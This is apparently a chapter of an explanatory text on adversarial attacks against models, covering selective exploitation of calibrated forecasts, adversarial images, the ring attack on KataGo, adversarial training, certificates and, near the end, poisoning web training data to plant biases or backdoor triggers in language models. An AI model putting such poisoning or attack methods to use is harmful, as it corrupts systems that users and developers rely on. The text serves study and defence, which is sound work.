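A guarantee about a model's average performance depends on new cases having the same mix as the sample. Moving the model to a new hospital can unintentionally change that mix. An opponent can also change it deliberately by choosing which cases to submit, without altering the model or any of its inputs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model is 90% confident of every answer but right on only 20 of the 100 rare cases. Suppose a buyer who trusts the model will pay 0.90 for a ticket that is worth 1 if a given answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. If sellers offer tickets on all 1,000 cases, the buyer pays 900 and collects 900. If a seller offers tickets only on rare cases, each ticket is worth 0.20 on average, so the buyer loses an average of 0.70 per ticket.

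The seller only needs to know which questions are of the rare kind, not their answers. Even if rare cases make up only 20% of the tickets instead of 10%, the buyer loses about 0.08 per ticket.

Offering to trade in both directions at 0.90 is also dangerous. An opponent can then sell the 100 rare tickets and buy the 900 common ones, which are worth 0.98 each. That earns 70 on each kind, or an average of 0.14 per ticket, which matches the 14-point error we found when we sorted the answers by kind. The opponent chooses only which side of each bet to take. The cases still arrive in exactly the proportions of the sample, and the model is perfectly calibrated on them.

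### Buying houses from people who know them

Economists use the term adverse selection for deals in which the people who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous. Suppose a company values houses with a model whose errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the true value. The company offers each owner its estimate. Owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that. They refuse the half of the offers that are too low, so the company buys only houses it has overvalued. Its average overpayment is

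$$E[e \mid e > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8 \times 5\% = 4\%$$

where *e* is the error and σ its standard deviation. That is $16,000 on a $400,000 house. An audit of all the valuations would find no bias, because the bias exists only among the houses the company ends up owning.

No cut to the offers can bring the overpayment to zero as long as owners refuse anything below the true value. If the company cuts every offer by 4%, owners accept only when the estimate is more than 4% too high, and the company still overpays by 2.8%. The business needs owners who will accept less than the true value, for instance to avoid months of viewings.

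| Owners will give up | Company cuts its offers by | Offers accepted | Average price against true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | +4.0% |
| 0% | 4% | 21% | +2.8% |
| 4% | 4% | 50% | 0.0% |
| 4% | 6% | 34% | −0.7% |
| 1% | 4% | 27% | +2.1% |

A company's gains from customers who aren't selecting against it can cover its losses to those who are. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) found this on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Market makers quote prices and let others decide whether to trade. In 41.6 million trades, informed traders moved prices more in markets about a single company or person than in broad ones, yet market makers earned twice as much per contract in the narrow markets. Other traders in those markets bought too many "yes" contracts on events that mostly didn't happen, and their losses covered what the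 market makers lost to informed traders.

### Zillow Offers

iBuyers are companies that use automated valuations to make cash offers for homes within hours. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied iBuyers' purchases up to 2018. The companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes nearby, which suggests that sellers accepted less in return for speed. They bought nothing in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, and they earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy. These patterns fit adverse selection, since owners know about things an algorithm has trouble assessing, such as the view from a house or the state of the house next door.

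The property website Zillow ran one of these businesses, Zillow Offers. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, so it had written down their value by $304 million, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow still had 7,000 homes to sell for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the company's error was very roughly 8% of the price.

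Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". On this account, Zillow overestimated what all the houses would sell for some months later, and would have lost money whoever the sellers were. House prices were still rising in most places in 2021, but a forecast can be too high if it assumes that prices will rise faster than they do.

A shortage of capacity is another possible explanation. Zillow had stopped signing new contracts in October, citing a backlog of renovations, and it gave similar reasons for the quarter's disappointing revenue. A backlog explains why homes sold slowly, but not why they were worth less than Zillow had paid, except that a longer wait meant Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead.

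Buchak and colleagues argue that the speed of the 2021 market made it especially prone to adverse selection. In June 2021 the typical listed home had a buyer within 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Owners who can sell that quickly have little reason to accept a lower price for speed, so those who still accept an iBuyer's offer are mostly those whose homes it has overvalued. In the researchers' simulation of such a market, shown in the last row of the table, about 80% of the homes that an iBuyer bought after judging them sound were of low quality. The right response was to buy fewer homes, as other iBuyers appear to have done in late 2021, while Zillow expanded.

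That argument comes from a model fitted to earlier years, not from Zillow's own purchases, and Buchak and colleagues decline to name a precise cause of Zillow's losses. It would help to compare the houses Zillow bought with those whose owners turned it down. If the forecasts were simply too high, both groups should have fallen short of their valuations by the same amount. If owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high, the purchased houses should have fallen further short. Adverse selection is well supported for the industry, but Zillow's announcement doesn't include this comparison, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the $304 million adverse selection explains.

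The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Suppose that, in addition to the errors on single houses, valuations across a city are 5% too high for half the year and 5% too low for the other half. The valuations are still unbiased over the year, but owners who know the true value accept 84% of the offers in the first half and 16% in the second, and the average overpayment rises from 4% to 5.8%. If sellers suddenly start accepting many more offers, the company has some reason to suspect that its prices are too high. But acceptances won't rise in this way if owners make the same mistake about the market as the company.

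### The optimizer's curse

Selection can do harm even without an opponent. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated, so on average it is worth less than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with a hundred it averages 2.51.

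The same thing happens to anyone who chooses a model by its test score. If ten models are all 90% accurate and a developer tests each on its own sample of 1,000 cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.95 points. The best score will average about 91.5%, but the model with that score will still be 90% accurate in use.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of the options vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, the standard Bayesian adjustment is

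$$\text{adjusted value} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

When τ and σ are equal, the adjustment halves every estimate's distance from the mean. The best of ten estimates is then on average 2.18 standard errors above the mean before adjustment and 1.09 after it, which is the option's average true value. If the options are all equally good, τ is zero and the adjustment removes the whole apparent advantage. But somebody has to supply *m* and τ, and a poor guess brings back some of the disappointment. The curse is milder when the options do differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulated figures did not change that conclusion.

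People who bet on a model's forecasts face the curse too, because they choose questions on which the model and the market disagree. A large disagreement may reflect information missing from the market price, or a large error in the model. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) applied several betting rules to past forecasts by 18 AI models. Staking money in proportion to the disagreement returned 29% for Claude Fable 5 and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concentrating it on the largest disagreements lowered those returns by 27 and 22 percentage points. But a rule that staked less on larger disagreements did even worse, so the disagreements did contain real information. These were simulations in which bets didn't move prices. By contrast, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that no poll-based model would have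 made money against Kalshi's prices in any group of presidential contests, even before fees.

### Coherence rules out a sure loss

The oldest safeguard for a forecaster who has to quote prices to all comers is coherence, which means that the stated probabilities fit together as a single probability distribution. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no opponent can construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets at those prices that guarantees the opponent a profit.

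Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for Dutch books in 15 language models' forecasts of the next day's share prices. One model gave a share's return a 40.00% chance of falling in one range, a 38.33% chance of falling in the adjacent range, and an 81.67% chance of falling in either. An opponent could buy tickets on the two separate ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sell a ticket on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the opponent keeps the difference of 0.0334.

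Every model was incoherent to some degree. The largest guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the question could make incoherence ten times worse. The models' Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

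Checking coherence requires no outcomes, so it is useful for events that haven't happened yet, but it can't show whether the probabilities are any good. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. So is the model in the 1,000 cases, if it gives each answer a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong. The seller of rare tickets isn't guaranteed a profit, because one ticket in five pays out, but can expect to gain 0.70 per ticket.

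### Calibration rules out gains from relabelling

Calibration protects people who act on the forecasts. In the earlier umbrella example, carrying an unneeded umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, so carrying is better when the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days with a 40% forecast, and a walker carries an umbrella on those days and no others. Her average loss on those days is 0.8, and it would fall to 0.6 if she replaced every decision to carry the umbrella with a decision to leave it at home. Swap regret is the most that anyone could have gained from such replacements.

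*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) restates a result of Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever they are deciding and whatever is at stake. A person has swap regret if they would have done better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. Poor calibration may still not harm a particular person. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50% will leave it at home whether the forecast is 40% or the correct 20%.

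Forecasts have to be calibrated on the cases that actually arrive, even if an opponent chooses them. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run against any opponent by learning each outcome before making the next forecast and picking forecasts partly at random. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who can work out the forecast in advance can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast will then be wrong by at least 50 points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) shows that the opponent can do the same if the forecast is announced before they act.

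This protection extends to repeated games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent of a player whose swap regret vanishes cannot gain more, on average over the long run, than by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the player respond to it. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), however, the protection can be very slow to take effect, and games in which players have private information, such as selling a house, require stronger conditions.

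*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) describes a simple correction that replaces each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. The ticket example shows how slowly this can work. Suppose the buyer prices tickets this way after the original 1,000 cases, and the seller then brings only rare ones. The price starts at 0.90 and is still about 0.55 after 1,000 more tickets, because the average still includes the old common cases. The buyer loses about 0.49 a ticket over those 1,000 tickets, compared with 0.70 without the correction. The average loss eventually goes to zero.

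Calibration also doesn't prevent the two-way trade. The opponent who sold rare tickets and bought common ones made 140 from a perfectly calibrated model. The buyer had no swap regret, because every forecast was the same and gave no basis for treating tickets differently.

### Calibration on named groups

To stop that trade, the forecasts must be right on average for rare and common cases separately, as multicalibration requires. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain how to get close to this even when an opponent picks the cases and outcomes. The forecaster names some features in advance, keeps a running total of past errors on each, and chooses every new forecast so that no outcome can push those totals further in the direction they already lean. After *T* cases, the average errors satisfy

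$$\left\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - p_t)\,\Phi(x_t, p_t) \right\| \le \frac{M}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ is the outcome (1 or 0), Φ lists the features and *M* is the largest length that list can have.

With "rare" and "common" as the two features, *M* is 1. After 10,000 cases, the errors on rare cases can add up to at most 100 tickets' worth. If all 10,000 cases were rare, the forecasts are within one point of the truth on average, and if 1,000 were rare, within ten points. If only 100 were rare, the bound is 100 points, which is too loose to be useful. The guarantee is therefore tightest for the group an opponent uses most, and an opponent who slips in a few rare cases can't take much in total. An opponent who trades both ways, depending on the kind of case, now earns at most 141 over the 10,000 cases. The original model would have lost 1,400 to the same strategy.

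This method works even if the opponent sees each forecast first. That is consistent with the result about announced forecasts because this method guarantees less. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, and the opponent makes it rain only after a 49% forecast. Forecasts and rain both average 50%, so the total error is nearly zero, although each forecast on its own is wrong by about 50 points.

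A forecaster can meet such guarantees without knowing anything. When all days are in one group, Perdomo and Recht's method predicts rain with certainty if it rained the day before, and a dry day with certainty if it didn't. The number of wet days it predicts is never off by more than one, however bad its individual forecasts are. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

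The larger gap is in the features the model leaves out, because an opponent can select on any of them. If a house-buying company never records the view, its price estimates can be right on average for every neighborhood, age and size of house, and it can still buy too many homes that face a wall. The company could try to treat accepted offers as another group, since its losses occur there, but it doesn't know which houses belong to that group until it names a price, and a different price would change the group.

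## How do unusual or altered inputs exploit what a model has learned?

An opponent who can alter a case can often create an error instead of having to find a case that the model already gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered or chosen on purpose to make a model err. The best known is the panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which Launchbury used in his criticism. The network gave the original photograph only a 58% chance of being a panda. Adding a pattern that changed each color value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record made the network label it a gibbon with high confidence. An attacker can also alter an input to change the model's stated confidence without changing the label.

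### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda with simple arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies each color value in a photograph by a weight and adds up the results. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colors each, has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score moves by

$$\text{shift} = \varepsilon \times m \times n$$

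where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. With a change of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is about 10.5. If that widens the gap between two answers' scores by 10.5, the softmax multiplies the odds between them by more than 36,000.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows with the square root of *n*, which is 388, so the score moves by only about 0.03. A model can therefore handle a grainy photograph well and still fail on an equally faint pattern.

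A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same weakness. They used a network to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase its loss, then changed every pixel a little in that direction. On handwritten digits, changes of a quarter of the brightness range left the digits readable to people but made one network wrong 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

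*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so the paper traced which pieces the straight line from a photograph to its altered version crossed. There were many, and lines in the attack's direction crossed more than lines in random directions. A network is therefore not a single linear function around each photograph. The arithmetic may still be roughly right, since the attack works and the arithmetic requires only that most of the small pushes add up. But it doesn't explain what, if anything, the attacker's pattern represents in the model.

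### Too little data, or fragile clues?

Adversarial examples may arise because models have seen too few training examples. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described an artificial problem in which a learner needs only one example to classify new cases well. To classify them well after small worst-case changes, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. For inputs the size of the photograph above, that would be hundreds of times as many. If so, adversarial examples are a kind of estimation error, and enough data would remove them.

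Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that models learn them because training rewards anything predictive. Let *f(x)* be a number computed from photograph *x*, and let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if

$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

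and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to every photograph:

$$E\bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\bigr] > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, so it helps to tell them apart. An attacker who can shift it by 0.3 can lower the cat average to −0.2, and the texture then indicates a dog. A feature that averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs would still average 0.7 in cats after the same attack.

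Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether such fragile features exist in real photographs.

1. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class, say cat.
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat. It still looked like a dog to a person.
3. They labelled it "cat" and put it in a new training set, and repeated this for the whole collection.
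4. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new class at random. In the other, they gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
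|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking, because a model that had learned from what people see in those photographs would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. If the alterations had been quirks of the first model, the second model could not have learned anything about normal photographs from them, so at least some of the alterations carry real information about the label.

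Not all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns that a model has learned. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how real the fragile features are, because it found that they help when a model learns from labels but are of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

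The account by Ilyas and colleagues seems the best supported of the three. It is compatible with the linear account, which describes how an attacker's changes add up but doesn't identify the result. It also explains why an alteration designed for one model often works on another, since models trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile clues. On this account, the panda resembles the padded school essay, in which a pupil can raise the mark by exaggerating a feature that really does predict it. Training on more photographs of the same kind won't stop a model from relying on such a clue, because the clue still predicts the label in them.

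### Beating a Go program without playing well

The game of Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable model is free of such weaknesses, because programs play it far better than people do and an attacker can make only legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, learned the game by playing against itself.

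Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program could run a copy of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position, but had no access to its weights. The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead, and a rule against early passing stopped it completely.

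The researchers then trained the attacker against the patched program and got a much stronger attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, although a human player would clearly see the danger. KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions, called visits, before each move. At 4,096 visits, when it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

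In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

Amateurs easily beat the attacking program at Go. But an expert player on the team learned its method by studying its games, and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anybody.

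KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others. They alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and they rebuilt the program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The table also includes one result for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI.

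| Version of the program | Attack | Visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
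| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking stones back. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one often fails against another.

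The defenses partly worked. KataGo never lost to the original attacker after training on ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. The new attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program, but it won very little once that program searched more. But none of the defenses that learned to stop known attacks also stopped new ones. Since the vision transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would seek.

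In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. That result doesn't bear on the ring attack, because Shin won by playing well under favorable conditions. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, had five hours on his clock while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The attacking program beats KataGo without free stones, even though it would lose to a club player.

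### Turtles and road signs

The panda attack needs exact control of every pixel. An attacker who alters a real object lacks that control, because distance, angle, lighting and blur all change the pixels that reach the model. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues handled this variation by designing a pattern to fool a standard classifier on average over many simulated views. They printed it on a plastic turtle and took 100 photographs. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2.

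The same year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier, and it was given only cropped pictures of the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in a whole street scene. Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on two standard detection programs, and both still recognized them. Eykholt's group then designed new stickers to fool one of those programs, and it missed the sign in 63.5% of frames filmed outdoors.

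In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported that published attacks on sign-reading systems were much less successful overall on commercial cars than on researchers' own models, although some worked every time on a particular function of a particular car. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep it hidden during the car's whole approach. Physical attacks can work on commercial cars, but their success rate on one model is a poor guide to their success on another system.

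### Training on the attacks

The most widely studied defense is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after the worst change within a limit ε:

$$\min_\theta \; E\Bigl[\max_{|\delta|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and *L* for the loss. At each step, the algorithm searches for the small change to each photograph that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed photograph. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this on handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, as one would expect from the arithmetic about random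 changes.

Searching for the change to an input that most harms a model's accuracy takes a lot of computation, and a quicker search can make the model seem more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model trained against an attack that takes only one step. The model was 84.89% accurate on normal photographs, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. A model trained with the paper's own one-step method was 42.43% accurate under the same stronger attack and 79.81% accurate on normal photographs.

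New attacks have broken defenses often enough that researchers distrust those tested only by their inventors. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which adversarial training countered one-step attacks, multi-step attacks followed, and the defense designed against those was broken too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. The paper also cites a complaint that AutoAttack's changes to inputs are often large enough to detect easily.

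In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated how much ordinary accuracy all 186 defended models on the leaderboard lose in exchange for this protection, compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average loss alongside robust accuracy, which is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Photographs | Limit on the change | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost in points |
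|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The drop for CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points when only exact matches are included.

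The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can change each pixel value by about 3% of the brightness range. A leading model from October 2020 scored about 66% under attack, so progress has been steady but slow. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. CIFAR-10 is also an easy task, on which the best undefended model is right 99.5% of the time when there is no attack.

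Adversarial training stops a model from using fragile features, so if those features predict the label, the model will probably lose some accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this loss isn't inevitable, describing a problem with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution that adversarial training finds and ordinary training misses. Tseng and colleagues note that playing Go well doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, yet the defenses failed there too.

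### Certificates

A leaderboard score shows only that certain attacks failed. A certified defense gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, asks the network about each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share *p* of the votes, it can't change as long as the attacker moves the photograph by less than

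$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The guarantee works because a small shift in the photograph barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote can't swing far.

With σ at 0.25 and 99% of the votes for "panda", *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, which is a small distance. Changing each of the 150,528 values by one brightness step, as in the panda attack, moves the photograph by about 1.5. A white sticker over a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels moves it by about 35.

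Smoothing lowers accuracy considerably. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of photographs at a distance of 0.5. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy was 67%, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without smoothing. When they raised the certified distance to 1, the share of photographs with certified correct answers fell to 37% and ordinary accuracy fell to 57%. Each certificate also required the model to classify 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph. Wrong answers can be certified too, because a certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same.

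### Would a real attacker bother?

Sceptics object that much of this research assumes abilities that few real attackers have. The panda attack used the network's internal calculations and assumed that the altered file would reach the network without further changes. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues added that real attackers seldom need to keep a change invisible and usually have simpler options, such as knocking down a stop sign to make cars miss it.

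Wang and colleagues made the same objection to a rival attack on KataGo, which added two moves to the board. They remarked that an opponent able to force moves on KataGo could simply make it resign. Their own attack is harder to dismiss because it used only legal moves, and a person carried it out by hand against a bot on a public server without seeing its weights. An attacker can also practice on a free model and then try the resulting attack on a closed one, though success often drops sharply. The program trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. The human expert, who understood the idea and could adapt it, also beat Leela Zero.

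Whether a defense is worth having depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. On CIFAR-10, an undefended model is right 99.5% of the time on normal photographs and almost never under attack, while a defended model is right 93.6% of the time on normal photographs and 75.28% of the time under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the defended model is better only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the photographs. A company that sorts holiday pictures will never see that many. For a face scanner at a border, a far smaller share could justify the defense, because attackers will choose to cause the most harmful errors.

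## How can training data be used to plant a bias?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a model's training data to change what the model learns. This lets the attacker create errors instead of having to find existing ones. The gaps in hospital records and surveys arise by accident, whereas data poisoning is deliberate. Launchbury thought Tay's training data had been poisoned.

No step in ordinary training checks who wrote an example or why. A language model lowers its log loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which the same word always follows an odd phrase that occurs nowhere else. The prediction with the lowest loss then gives that word a probability of 100% after the phrase, whether the rest of the text runs to a million documents or a billion. If the 250 documents instead praise one make of car, and 10,000 genuine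 documents prefer its rival, the planted documents are only 2.4% of the text on the subject. With 20,000 genuine documents, they are 1.2%. Real networks don't match frequencies this exactly, but the example shows why the amount of text an attacker needs depends on the aim.

Attackers may want to lower a model's overall accuracy, shift its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that backdoors don't reduce accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary test won't reveal them.

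Lowering a model's general accuracy takes the most bad text. Suppose the weights would otherwise sit at a smooth minimum of the loss, and a small share ε of bad text moves them by an amount proportional to ε. The damage should then grow with ε², so a tenth of the bad text would do a hundredth of the harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text. They found that the damage followed a power of ε with a non-integer exponent, which a smooth minimum can't explain. They suggest that the large influence of rare, extreme examples causes this.

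### Reaching the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could alter training data in practice, which earlier research had assumed. Many large image datasets were only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could have changed the images that later developers received. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. Some earlier attacks had needed no larger a share of the images, although those attackers could also change the captions.

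Datasets that copied Wikipedia at set times had a different weakness. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made in those minutes keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind, and warned the datasets' maintainers before publishing.

Text that outsiders add to web pages has to get through more stages to reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this for public comments without posting any on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web archive. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of one open dataset. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would yield a poisoned document in the final data. Getting 250 documents in would mean trying about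 190,000 pages, most of which don't take comments.

### A fixed number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison. For the largest model in the new study, 0.1% of the training data would have been about 155,000 documents.

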